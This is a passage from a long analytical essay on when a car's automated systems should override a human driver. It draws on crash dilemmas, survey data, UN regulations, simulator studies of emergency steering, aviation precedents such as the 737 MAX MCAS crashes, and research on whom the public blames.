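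Changing the harm scores does not help much. If the ethicist considers the pedestrian's death worse, the harm clause favours leaving the driver alone, but the lane clause still favours taking control, so the result is a tie no matter how much worse the ethicist considers the death.

The score would also be the same if the passengers were strangers, or if they had shouted at him to swerve. An ethicist could split the feature into harm to people in the car and harm to people outside it, which would at least make a conflict visible. Consent is harder to add because it changes whether the driver has wronged a passenger, not how badly the passenger is hurt. A car's sensors also couldn't supply a score for friendship, since a seat sensor cannot distinguish a close friend from a hitchhiker.

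Even with better features, the program would need ethicists to judge the case. They would probably disagree about the ravine, and Anderson and Anderson think machines should not decide cases on which ethicists disagree.

### Whose decision is it?

One reason to let the driver decide whether to steer towards the barrier is that he will have to answer for the decision to his friends' families and perhaps to a court.

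The philosopher Jason Millar raised a similar question about driverless cars in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma*. In his "tunnel problem", a car is carrying you, its only passenger, towards a narrow tunnel when a child runs out and trips in front of the entrance. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill you. Millar thinks who should decide is as important as what the car should do. In an article for The Conversation, he compares the choice to an end-of-life decision. Doctors should respect a cancer patient's decision about whether to have chemotherapy. Engineers who settle the tunnel problem in advance for everyone risk what Millar calls "paternalism by design".

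This argument is in one way stronger when a human is driving, because the car would have to take the decision away from him. But a patient can refuse chemotherapy only for himself, whereas this driver is deciding for three friends. The medical comparison also leaves out the person on the road. A reader of the Oxford blog Practical Ethics suggested a better comparison, in which two patients need the same organ and the doctors let one of them choose who gets it.

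The philosopher Roger Crisp, whose post that reader was answering, begins with a car driven by a person. People disagree about whether the driver may hit the child, but few would say it is wrong for her to give up her own life by swerving. Crisp concludes that it is reasonable to think she should swerve, to minimise her chance of doing wrong. This argument works for a driver who is alone. With friends in the car, she risks doing wrong either way, because many people would condemn a driver who sacrificed them. Another reader asked why a child should die just for being in the car rather than on the road.

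In a poll reported in the Open Roboethics Institute's *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?*, 44 per cent of respondents said the passenger should decide the outcome of the tunnel problem, 33 per cent said lawmakers and 12 per cent said manufacturers or designers. Asked what the car should do, 64 per cent said it should drive on and kill the child. Only about 110 people took part, all self-selected and more than four-fifths of them men. The passenger in the scenario was also alone, so the poll is weak evidence about cases where friends are in danger.

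The best reply to the argument from responsibility is that blaming the driver afterwards does not help friends who have died. He is responsible for the swerve, but that does not mean he was entitled to risk their lives.

Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues argue that an individual driver faces a moral question, while the rules for driverless cars are a political matter that a community must settle together. This distinction still applies when a human is driving, so whether cars in general should stop a driver from swerving is a political question, even though the decision to swerve is a moral one for the driver.

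### What he owes his friends

People owe their friends things they do not owe strangers. If a man can save only one of two drowning people, and one is his friend, few would blame him for saving the friend. This seems to support leaving the driver in control, since he knows what he and his friends owe one another and the car has no information about it.

The comparison fails because the rescuer did not push anyone into the water, whereas the driver is in charge of the vehicle that threatens the pedestrian. Friendship also counts against the swerve, because steering his friends towards a ravine may violate any special duty he has to protect them. For a car designed to take friendship into account, that would be a reason to stop him.

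Surveys suggest that people judge a sacrifice differently when someone close to them would die. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) questioned Americans about driverless cars that could sacrifice their passengers. While 76 per cent thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians, only 23 per cent approved of doing so to save one. In a survey where the sacrifice would save ten or twenty pedestrians, imagining a family member in the car lowered people's moral rating of it, though the rating stayed a little above the middle of the scale.

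On a scale that went up to 100, respondents' median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them.

The swerve towards the ravine involves a single pedestrian and loved ones in the car, both of which lowered approval. The respondents would probably have disapproved of it, although the cases they judged involved certain death rather than a 20 per cent risk.

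One of the six surveys included a human driver who could sacrifice himself. Respondents considered this about as moral as the same sacrifice by an algorithm, but they were less willing to have the law force a human to make it. This is a direct reason not to force drivers to swerve, but much weaker evidence about whether a car may stop them from swerving.

The Moral Machine is far larger but less useful here, because its cars had no driver and so no passenger could be the driver's friend. By 2018 it had gathered 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports that each participant answered thirteen dilemmas in which the car could stay on course or swerve. The people at risk differed in age, fitness and social status.

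Critics have also objected that participants had to favour one side. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray gave fewer than 1,000 people the option of treating both sides equally. Hölzer (2025) reports in *Enter Technico*, a review of a book on such dilemmas by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, that with this option the share who preferred to save people of high social status fell from 79.7 to 12.7 per cent. The book claims that 81.6 per cent still wanted to save the larger number of people. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and found that the figures appear to be reversed, with 81.6 per cent choosing equal treatment and only 17.9 per cent wanting to save more lives. If he is right, saving three friends rather than one pedestrian is a less popular reason for stopping the driver than the book's figure suggests.

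*Ethical guidelines for self-driving automobiles* (2017) explains that the German guidelines also forbid distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. Friendship is not on that list, but a car that ranked people by how much its driver liked them would go against the spirit of the rule. The rule applies to programmers, so it does not forbid a human driver from favouring friends.

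The guidelines are non-binding recommendations, according to Bird & Bird's *Ethics Committee of German Federal Ministry of Transport and Infrastructure publishes guidance* (2017). But Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, credits the commission's report with paving the way for Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving.

### Who would have killed the pedestrian?

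The strongest reason for not stopping the driver is that his manoeuvre will save the pedestrian's life. If the car turns the wheel back and hits her, the manufacturer's software will have killed or injured someone he was about to avoid hitting.

UN Regulation No. 79 already points this way, because it forbids automatic steering manoeuvres that lead the car to hit another road user, even to avoid a worse crash. Hölzer describes a similar rule in UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that drive the car themselves in its lane. Such a system may swerve only under three conditions:

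- The swerve is at least as safe as braking, both for the people in the car and for other road users.
- It does not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path.
- It does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

A self-driving car would probably not be allowed to swerve towards the ravine, because braking would be safer for its passengers. But it could not steer back towards the pedestrian either, because it would hit her. The regulation does not cover a car that overrules a human driver, but the reasons behind it apply to the driver too.

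Christoph Lütge, a member of the German commission, considered a very similar case in the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. A car is on a narrow road between a cliff face and a sharp drop when a child appears, too close for the car to stop. Lütge says that programmers cannot decide to sacrifice the driver, so the car should brake as hard as it can, because a program, unlike a human being, has no moral framework and no capacity to choose. His argument therefore does not restrict a human driver.

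The engineer Chris Gerdes bases his answer on traffic law. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he explains that every driver owes other road users a duty of care, which he and his collaborators at Ford want driverless cars to observe too. If someone runs a red light in front of such a car, he argues, it must do everything physically possible to avoid a collision "without dragging anybody else into it". It should resolve the conflict with the person who created it and not weigh one person's likely injuries against another's.

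If the pedestrian stepped out against a red light, she created the conflict, not the friends. The driver should then brake hard and use whatever room he has, but he should not endanger his friends by steering into the barrier. Gerdes derives the duty from the laws and court decisions that govern human drivers, so this part applies to a human driver more easily than most of the literature does.

The question is harder if the driver was speeding towards a crossing. He then created the conflict and ought to bear the risk himself, but his friends would be in any crash with him. Even if a swerve is wrong under Gerdes' principle, it doesn't follow that the car may undo it by running someone over.

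The best reply to these arguments is that leaving the driver in control is also a design decision, made by a manufacturer that could have prevented the three deaths and knew its software would sometimes allow such deaths. People who judge actions only by their results will see no difference between that decision and steering into the pedestrian. Other people will see a difference, including many who think the friends' deaths would be the greater loss.

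### What the car does not know

In the ravine example, stopping the driver reduces the expected number of deaths once each friend's risk of dying exceeds about 6.7 per cent, a third of the pedestrian's 20 per cent. To apply that threshold, the car would have to estimate the strength of a barrier, the depth of a drop and the pedestrian's next step in about half a second. Gerdes thinks such calculations are practically impossible even for a driverless car, because nobody can know what a particular impact will do. Hölzer adds that current systems cannot always tell how many people are involved. Both points apply equally to a car with a driver.

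The Moral Machine avoided this difficulty. Its creators acknowledge that its cars recognised everyone, and predicted who would live or die, with complete certainty.

Some philosophers conclude that simplified dilemmas are of little use for real cars. As *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* notes, Himmelreich also complains that these dilemmas treat car design as a purely moral problem and ignore the need for political agreement. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects four arguments for setting them aside, including that they will never happen. A simplified case can at least show what a judgement depends on. In the friends case, it depends on whether three people's claims outweigh one person's, which even perfect information from the car's sensors would not settle.

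One objection to the argument from poor information is that the driver also knows little. The car has measured its speed and the distance to the pedestrian, and it may have a map showing the ravine, which the driver may have forgotten. But steering back would replace an uncertain crash with an almost certain one, so the car's uncertainty is a stronger reason against steering back than against leaving the driver alone.

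### The friends' claim to protection

The driver's friends did not choose the manoeuvre and cannot get out of the car. If the car can protect them, they have a strong claim to that protection.

One answer is that the friends accepted the risk by getting in. The Open Roboethics Institute's *Results* reports that, in the tunnel poll, 11 per cent of those who would sacrifice the passenger thought that passengers enter an implicit "risk contract". However, that poll concerned a passenger riding alone in a driverless car. Friends who accept a lift do accept some risks, such as the driver misjudging a bend, and perhaps swerving to avoid a child. It is much less plausible that they agree to go over a cliff, and they plainly do not agree to an overtake while they are shouting at the driver to stop.

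The better reply is that the pedestrian has accepted even less risk than the friends have. They are entitled to protection from a reckless driver, but that does not mean the car may hit her to save them.

A second reason for intervening is that the driver may have panicked. *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* describes real drivers in such emergencies as simply doing what they can, with a mixture of hesitation and dissatisfaction. A driver who jerks the wheel within a fraction of a second may be acting on reflex, in which case the car isn't overriding a decision. The driver who swerves for a fox, for example, would probably be grateful that the car intervened.

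But quick reactions can still reflect what people value. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) reports that concern for the best overall outcome largely explained people's decisions when they drove a virtual car. Nobody's real friends were at risk, so the result may not hold on a mountain road. Even if the driver swerved out of pure panic, that removes only the objection that the car is overriding his choice, because stopping the swerve would still endanger the pedestrian in front of him.

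Drivers also make predictable mistakes, such as misjudging gaps when overtaking, or swerving to avoid an animal and forgetting the trees. A car with good records of such errors could reasonably treat a manoeuvre as dangerous if it usually ends badly. One objection is that an average is a poor guide to a driver who knows the road and may know, for example, that there is a flat field behind the hedge. This objection doesn't apply to a driver overtaking on a blind crest, because knowing the road doesn't tell him whether a car is coming.

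### Braking without steering against him

Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, argues that in a crash a driverless car should by default brake rather than swerve. Swerving creates new risks that the car cannot control, because other people may react unpredictably. If a human driver has already begun to swerve, turning the wheel back would be another sudden manoeuvre with the same risks, so Hölzer's reasoning suggests that the car should brake but leave the steering to the driver.

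Braking during the swerve would help a good deal. Suppose the tyres can provide a total acceleration of 8 metres per second squared and the swerve uses 5 of it. Because braking and turning act at right angles, √(8² − 5²), or about 6 metres per second squared, is left for braking. Over the 15 metres to the pedestrian, the car slows from 70 to about 50 km/h and loses half its kinetic energy. The driver also has about 0.9 seconds to move sideways instead of 0.8, so he is more likely to miss her.

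Like brake assist, this intervention helps the driver do what he is already trying to do. He still chooses the direction, the pedestrian is safer, and his friends hit the barrier at a lower speed. It would work for the fox too, perhaps with resistance in the steering wheel that he could overcome. For the blind overtake, it is better for the car to keep him behind the lorry from the start.

Braking may not save the three friends if the barrier gives way even at 50 km/h. The car could then save them only by steering into the pedestrian, and people who agreed on every fact would still disagree about whether it should.

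## Should the driver always be able to overrule the car?

A manufacturer could avoid choosing between the pedestrian and the driver's friends by building a car that returns control whenever the driver resists. International law generally favours this design but does not require it in every case.

### What the Vienna Convention requires

The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), or Vienna Convention, sets common traffic rules for most of Europe and many other countries. Article 8 requires every driver to be able to control their vehicle at all times. The same sentence covers people guiding animals, so the drafters were probably not thinking of cars that brake by themselves. The rule in Article 13 made Inagaki doubt that a car could lawfully act on its own decision.

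An amendment that took effect in March 2016 removed most of that doubt. It accepts any system that influences how a vehicle is driven if the system meets the relevant international technical regulations, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The convention therefore permits an intervention that the driver cannot override if a UN regulation allows it, and drivers' rights to override emergency braking and steering come mainly from those regulations.

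A later amendment, Article 34bis, covers cars that drive themselves and has been in force since 14 July 2022, according to Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2021), a Dutch government treaty record. It treats the requirement to have a driver as met while an automated system controls the car "on a sustained basis" and complies with national law. Seven governments explain in UNECE's *Report of the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety* (2020) that this does not apply to the systems covered by the 2016 amendment. A car that brakes by itself for two seconds therefore still has a driver in law, who remains responsible for controlling it.

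*UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems in June 2026. A car may soon be allowed to drive for hours with nobody at the wheel, while a car with a driver usually has to yield to the driver within a second. The contrast is less odd given that only the second car has a driver whose inputs can conflict with the system's.

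### A decision or a reflex

A driver who clamps the wheel during an automatic swerve may disagree with the car or may only be startled. The timing of his grip is a better clue than its force, which is not enough on its own to tell the two apart.

In the simulator study *Comparison of Steering Interventions in Time-critical Scenarios*, drivers damped the wheel's movement between 200 and 600 milliseconds. A deliberate response usually takes longer. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) conclude from earlier research that a surprised driver in an urgent situation needs 0.6 to 1.2 seconds to react by steering. Most resistance in the first half-second is therefore probably reflex.

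A car that yields to every reflex of its driver will abandon many good interventions. Suppose it swerves 100 times, rightly in 90 cases and wrongly in 10, and drivers resist 36 of the right swerves and 9 of the wrong ones. If the car always yields, it loses 36 good swerves to correct 9 bad ones. These numbers are invented, but drivers do tend to resist automatic steering. *Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention* (Fricke, Griesche and colleagues, 2015) tested 40 drivers in a simulator. Most reacted strongly at the wheel, and about half braked.

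Automatic braking raises the opposite problem, because drivers don't override it when they should. Paula and colleagues made a simulated car brake for no reason while it was steering and holding its speed. Drivers could cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 didn't, even though the researchers had told 16 of the 32 about the system in much the way a car's manual would. This is understandable, because most people assume that a car braking hard has something in front of it, and they are unlikely to think of accelerating towards something they can't see.

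### How a car can recognise a decision

The simplest override method is a force threshold, below which the car ignores the driver's steering. One experimental system at Delft University of Technology yielded to the driver at a torque of 0.2 newton metres. On a steering wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that is about 1 newton at the rim, the weight of a small apple. The UN limit for overriding emergency steering is fifty times as high. A low threshold suits an alert driver correcting a lane-keeping system, but in an emergency the driver would exceed it just by tightening his grip.

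A second deliberate action, such as pressing a button or releasing the accelerator and pressing it again, is a much clearer sign that the driver means to overrule the car. It suits a speed cap, or a car that is stopping because its driver seems to be unconscious, since the driver has several seconds to act. It is too slow for a swerve. Even a separate override pedal where the clutch used to be might not help, because people who learned in a manual car may stamp on it together with the brake when they panic.

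The car can also share the steering with the driver through haptic shared control, in which both apply torque to the wheel at once. The driver feels which way the car is steering and can relax his arms to let it steer or push harder to stop it, so control never passes abruptly from one to the other. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites a 2011 experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers had 1.4 seconds to avoid an obstacle. They hit it 15.2 per cent of the time with shared control and 21.2 per cent when steering alone.

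*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared shared control with the all-or-nothing Delft system. In a simulator, 24 drivers overtook traffic at 50 km/h on a two-way road, and in each automated drive the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. With shared control, drivers reacted sooner, used less peak force and kept further from a collision. The comparison of reaction times is not quite fair, because the researchers detected reactions differently in the two systems. The drivers were also correcting a faulty automated car rather than receiving help in an emergency. Still, the more drivers and the car pulled against each other, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them, which gives designers a reason to keep such struggles short.

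Shared control can also increase the resistance as the danger grows. *Validation of critical maneuvers based on shared control* (2024) describes a system that stiffens the wheel and gives the driver's input less weight when he starts an overtake that it classifies as unsafe. On the blind crest, the driver could still pull out, but he would have to push hard.

Finally, the car can ignore the driver's steering for a fixed time and then return control. This requires steer-by-wire, in which electronic signals rather than a steering column turn the road wheels.

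### What happened when drivers fought the steering

Hesse, Schieben and colleagues, in *Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance*, tested several of these methods at the German Aerospace Center. In their first experiment, a vehicle appeared ahead of a simulated car at 100 km/h, too close for braking to help. All ten drivers without assistance crashed. For another 30 drivers, a motor turned the wheel with up to 9.9 newton metres of torque, which is about 52 newtons at the rim of a wheel with a 19-centimetre radius and close to the UN limit. Only 12 of them avoided the crash, because the others held the wheel or steered back. Yet when the researchers then made the car swerve for no reason, 20 of the 30 failed to keep it within 0.85 metres of its path.

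The second experiment used a real car with steer-by-wire. The car's steering did not respond to the driver for 0.5 seconds. During the next 0.3 seconds the driver could retake control by countersteering, and after that the car returned control automatically. Of 15 drivers, 14 avoided the obstacle. When a motor turned the wheel but the driver stayed connected, all 15 hit it. When the car swerved falsely, every connected driver controlled the swerve, but no disconnected driver did, even at only 30 km/h.

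Hesse and colleagues had noticed that drivers countersteered by less than 22 degrees when a swerve was justified and by more than that when it was not. In a third experiment, they let drivers override the car by countersteering past this angle. The threshold detected disagreement well, since all 42 drivers exceeded it in the false alarm. But they took about 0.7 seconds to do so, and every car strayed more than 0.85 metres from its original path. A driver can turn a wheel 22 degrees in less than a tenth of a second, so nearly all the delay came from noticing the swerve and deciding to resist.

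*The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020) found the same conflict with 48 drivers in a simulator at the University of Michigan. Pedestrians, deer and vehicles entered the road about one second ahead of a car travelling at 60 km/h. One group of drivers could not affect the steering during the car's swerve. Another group could push against a strong motor, and the last group against one about a third as strong. On the last drive, the car either failed to react to an obstacle or steered into oncoming traffic for no reason.

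| Driver's influence | Collisions when the car swerved correctly | Collisions when the car failed to swerve | Collisions when the car swerved for no reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Against a strong motor | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Against a weak motor | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The differences in the middle column could be due to chance, so this calculation ignores them. Let f be the share of swerves that are false. Excluding the driver causes fewer collisions than the weak motor if (1 − f) × 29/128 is greater than f × 5/8, which is true when f is below about 27 per cent. But a false swerve into oncoming traffic is likely to be worse than hitting a deer. If such a crash counts ten times as much as hitting a deer, f must be below 3.5 per cent for excluding the driver to be better. These limits are rough because each figure for false swerves comes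 from only eight drives, and the researchers had told the drivers that the car would always help them.

Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest making the car's steering strong when its confidence level is high and weak when it is low. This would combine the advantages of both designs if the confidence level were reliable, but a broken sensor can produce a wrong reading with high confidence.

### What aircraft can teach

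There are arguments for both Airbus's hard flight limits and Boeing's soft ones. An Airbus pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back and rely on the computer to climb as steeply as possible without stalling. But in February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew pulled out at around 5 g, twice what an Airbus normally allows. The pullout damaged the aircraft, but everyone survived. Supporters of soft limits cite this example, though hard limits might have prevented the roll that began the dive.

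The limit in both cases is physical, and engineers can calculate it before takeoff. The nearest equivalent in a car is the grip of its tyres, which anti-lock brakes already manage automatically. A lane marking is a different kind of limit, because a driver sometimes has a good reason to cross it.

The F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system resembles emergency steering more closely. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain and warns the pilot of a likely collision. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control. It acts so late that a pilot who meant to pull up would almost certainly have done so already. The pilot can also cancel the manoeuvre. The designers ranked avoiding harm and not impeding the pilot above preventing crashes. In 2016 a trainee over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the system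 pulled his aircraft out of its dive. By 2019 the US Air Force had credited it with saving at least seven pilots.

Drivers should not expect an automatic swerve to work as well as the F-16's system for avoiding the ground. That system avoids terrain that doesn't move, usually has empty sky to turn into, and meets no resistance from a pilot who is unconscious. The closest equivalent in a car is a system that stops it when the driver is unresponsive.

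Conflict between pilots and software can be fatal, as two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX showed. The aircraft's manoeuvring characteristics augmentation system (MCAS) pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor gave a false reading. The pilots raised the nose more than twenty times, but MCAS kept pushing it down until the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had not told pilots that the system existed. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March after a similar fault, killing 157 people.

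The pilots had ways to overrule MCAS. Switches on the control column interrupted it for a few seconds, and two others cut off its motor altogether. But pulling back on the column, which had stopped automatic nose-down adjustments on earlier 737s, had no effect on MCAS. An override is of little use unless it is the first thing a frightened person will try. Paula and colleagues found the same with the accelerator. A car also should not repeat an intervention on the same evidence, so if a driver has just cancelled its braking for a shadow, it should not brake for that shadow again a second later.

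The comparison with aviation fails in other respects. Aaron Steinfeld, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in PBS's *Can Autonomous Cars Learn to be Moral?* that pilots are thoroughly trained and regularly evaluated, and that they usually have time to work out what is happening, whereas a driver may have only a second or two. Airlines can also send every pilot to a simulator to practise overriding a new system, but nobody can require a car's second owner to read the manual.

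### Giving control back

Once the danger has passed, the car has to return control without creating a new hazard. After an emergency stop, it should hold the brakes until the driver acts deliberately, because a car with an automatic gearbox may otherwise creep forward while the driver is still dazed. If the driver is unconscious, the car should keep control.

Returning the steering to the driver is harder. If he is pushing against the steering motor when it cuts out, the car will swing the way he was pushing. Fading the motor out over about a quarter of a second reduces the jolt but prolongs a false intervention. With steer-by-wire, the steering wheel may be straight while the road wheels are turned, so the car has to realign them before it gives him back control.

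If the driver cancels a swerve halfway, the car could release the wheel at its current angle, straighten it or steer back to the original path. The driver probably wants to return to that path, but steering back keeps the car in control for longer. In the study that measured how drivers damp the wheel, longer interventions also made them overshoot more often. These points favour a short intervention and a quick release, at least when the road beside the car is clear.

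Being excluded from the steering did not make Bhardwaj's drivers slower to take it back, but they were expecting the request and only had to press a red button. Evidence from real roads suggests that resuming control takes longer than a button press. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) found that when drivers took over from an assistance system, their braking rose and fell quickly, but they were still making extra steering corrections several seconds later.

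The car might therefore share control for a while instead of handing it all back at once. In *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2021), 32 drivers took over from an automated car in a simulator, sometimes sharing control equally with it. Sharing kept them further from a collision on average. But when the vehicle ahead braked at the same time as the takeover request, several drivers crashed while sharing control. Those who did worse with sharing also reported a heavier mental workload. A driver who has just been frightened may not be able to tell how much of the braking is their own.

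### Is deferring to the driver neutral?

The Michigan results suggest that a manufacturer takes a side even if its cars always defer to the driver, and that what follows is not only the driver's doing. With the weak motor, drivers had 29 collisions that the car would have avoided if they could not have interfered. A manufacturer that knows this and chooses the weak motor accepts that some pedestrians will be hit because startled drivers held the wheel. If it prevents drivers from interfering instead, it accepts some head-on crashes.

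Letting the driver overrule the car also looks neutral mainly because cars used not to intervene. If a manufacturer now let drivers cancel stability control by gripping the wheel, more of them would skid off the road, and nobody would call that change neutral. Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, asked a related question about delaying automated cars until they are perfect: "How many lives might we be losing while we wait?"

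So deference to the driver needs a justification like any other design, and one good justification concerns responsibility. George and colleagues use a standard called meaningful human control, which has two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant people's reasons, and responsibility for what it does must be traceable to at least one human being. A driver override helps meet both conditions when the driver has made a decision, but neither when he has merely flinched, because a flinch is not a reason and few people would blame him for it. Stability control may meet the first condition better than a soft swerve does, since it takes the car where the driver is steering.

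A stronger justification is that a software fault in a million cars will recur wherever the same conditions do, as one did in two 737s less than five months apart. A driver who misjudges a swerve endangers only the people around one car. Until the manufacturer finds a software fault, drivers who can overrule the car are the main protection against it. That is a reason to accept some deaths caused by drivers wrongly cancelling interventions, and a manufacturer could try to estimate how many.

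An override helps only when drivers have time to use it. All 42 drivers in Hesse's third experiment tried to overrule a false swerve, and all were too late. The right to overrule the car protects almost nobody from a manoeuvre that quick, so the manufacturer has to make false swerves extremely rare before it sells the system.

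## What do drivers accept, and whom do people blame?

Even where the law allows an intervention, a manufacturer has to consider whether drivers will leave it switched on and who will be blamed if it kills somebody. Surveys give some idea of what drivers will accept, and experiments with hypothetical crashes suggest whom the public will blame.

### A warning, a stiffer pedal or a cap

Drivers are more willing to let a car warn them that they are speeding than to let it limit their speed. *Most drivers would be OK with anti-speeding tech in vehicles, survey shows* (IIHS, 2024) reports a survey in which Ian Reagan randomly assigned 1,802 American drivers to three groups and asked each group about one form of intelligent speed assistance. The figures in the first row combine each driver's answers to several questions.

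| | Warning | Stiffer pedal | Speed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find it acceptable | 64% | 50% | 52% |
| Accept that it turns on at the start of every trip | nearly 60% | 51% | 48% |
| Want it in their next car if most other cars have it | 65% | 51% | 52% |
| Want it if their insurer charges them less for not speeding | about 70% | about 70% | about 70% |

With about 600 people in each group, chance could easily explain the gap between the pedal and the cap, but not the gap between the warning and the cap. The cap did as well as the pedal, which is a little surprising because a driver can push through a stiff pedal. But each driver read about only one system, and people who had read about both might have preferred the pedal.

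Support for the speed cap was about 18 percentage points higher when it came with an insurance discount than when most other cars had it. This suggests that much of the resistance is not a matter of principle, because someone who thinks it wrong for a car to limit his speed should not change his mind for a cheaper premium. About 30 per cent did not agree even with the discount, and some of them may object to any cap.

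Support also rose if the system acted only when drivers were 10 mph over the limit, instead of 1 or 2 mph over. Nearly 80 per cent would then accept the warning. New York's limiters had a similar margin and did nothing about milder speeding, so the margin that increases support may also make the system less useful.

IIHS did not compare a cap that drivers can override with one they cannot. About half of the drivers asked about the pedal or the cap said they would override it frequently, so the 52 per cent who accept a cap should not count as supporters of one they cannot override. Some of them probably accept it because they expect to be able to override it.

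### For everyone or only for offenders

More American drivers would require speed limiters for convicted speeders than would require a warning in every new car. Zhang and Steinbach (2026), in *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*, report on 2,699 people who had driven in the previous month. Zhang and Steinbach (2025), in *2024 Traffic Safety Culture Index*, put the same proposals to 2,704 drivers a year earlier. Both researchers work for the research foundation of AAA, the American motoring organisation.

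| Proposal | August 2024 | July–August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Require serious convicted speeders to use a device that stops them exceeding the limit | 69% | 72% |
| Require a device in all new cars that warns drivers when they exceed the limit | 56% | 59% |
| Use cameras to fine drivers more than 10 mph over the limit on residential streets | 46% | 47% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the rises between the two years could be due to chance. The 13-point gap between the limiter and the warning is too large to be due to chance, and it appeared in both years.

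People like the limiter more, even though it is much harsher, because they think it is meant for other drivers. About half of the drivers in the 2025 survey admitted that they had recently driven 15 mph over the limit on a freeway, but 78 per cent thought they drove more safely than other people and only 1 per cent thought they drove less safely. Drivers who think this can support limiters for dangerous speeders without expecting one in their own cars.

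Support for alcohol detection fits the same explanation. AAA (2025) reported that 67 per cent of drivers in the 2024 survey wanted technology in all new cars to prevent drunk driving. That is 11 points more than the share who wanted a speed warning, even though a warning never stops anyone from driving. Only 7 per cent said they had driven after drinking in the past month, so most respondents had no reason to expect the technology to stop them.

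They may be wrong about that, because even a very accurate sensor would sometimes lock out sober people. AAA's president, Gene Boehm, said tools to prevent impaired driving "already exist", but the passive sensors were not yet ready for sale. People's support for a device that works is weak evidence that they would accept one that sometimes strands sober people.

Small changes in a question can also shift these figures. In the IIHS survey, roughly 65 per cent of the drivers asked about warnings thought it was a good idea to require them in all new cars. AAA found 56 per cent support for nearly the same proposal two months after IIHS published its result. A difference of 5 points between two surveys is therefore weak evidence of which intervention people prefer.

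### What drivers leave switched on

Checking the settings of real cars avoids the problem of how survey questions are worded. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* found visual speed warnings switched on in 71 per cent of vehicles, but audible ones in only 14 per cent. In the survey, 64 per cent of respondents had said that a warning with both sound and a visual alert was acceptable.

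The 14 per cent is close to the 10 per cent implied by European carmakers' prediction that drivers would be 90 per cent likely to switch off a system that used sounds. But a setting can reflect the factory default as well as the driver's preference. If some cars leave the factory with the sound off, many of their owners may never have heard it. European cars turn speed assistance back on at every start, so the figures that manufacturers there must report will be a better test of what drivers want.

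Fewer drivers now switch off drift correction, according to the paper's title. Experience is also more informative than opinion for emergency braking, because most new cars already have it. Drivers who have used a system for a year know how often it bothers them, while the drivers in Reagan's survey were imagining a system that most of them had never used.

People's opinions also don't reliably predict how they behave. In the 2025 AAA survey, 93 per cent said it was very or extremely dangerous to text or email on a hand-held phone while driving, but 28 per cent had done it. Some drivers who sincerely approve of a speed cap will override it when they are late.

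### Hank and the robocar

Acceptance could change quickly after a well-publicised death, depending on whom people blame. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) tested whom people blame using short stories about a man called Hank. Awad and Levine (2020) revised the analysis and added two studies.

In one story about a missed intervention, Hank is driving at the speed limit on a mountain road when he rounds a bend and sees a man walking in his lane. He brakes, but the brakes fail. The other lane is empty, yet Hank decides to stay in his own. His car has "robocar" software that can override him, but it does not intervene either, and the man dies.

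In the matching story about a false intervention, the man is walking in the other lane. Hank correctly stays in his own, but the software overrides him, swerves and kills the man. Other participants read versions in which the software drives and Hank can override it, or in which Hank or the software drives alone.

Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each party was and how far each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings. Some participants rated the car and others its manufacturer, which the researchers also combined. These are the averages from the second study, which had 779 participants, 382 of whom read about shared control:

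| Who drives | Needless swerve: blame on Hank | Needless swerve: blame on the car or its maker | Failure to swerve: blame on Hank | Failure to swerve: blame on the car or its maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hank alone | 84.5 | 17.6 | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| Hank, but the software can override him | 24.0 | 78.2 | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| The software, but Hank can override it | 83.1 | 22.1 | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| The software alone | 29.6 | 80.6 | 32.6 | 75.6 |

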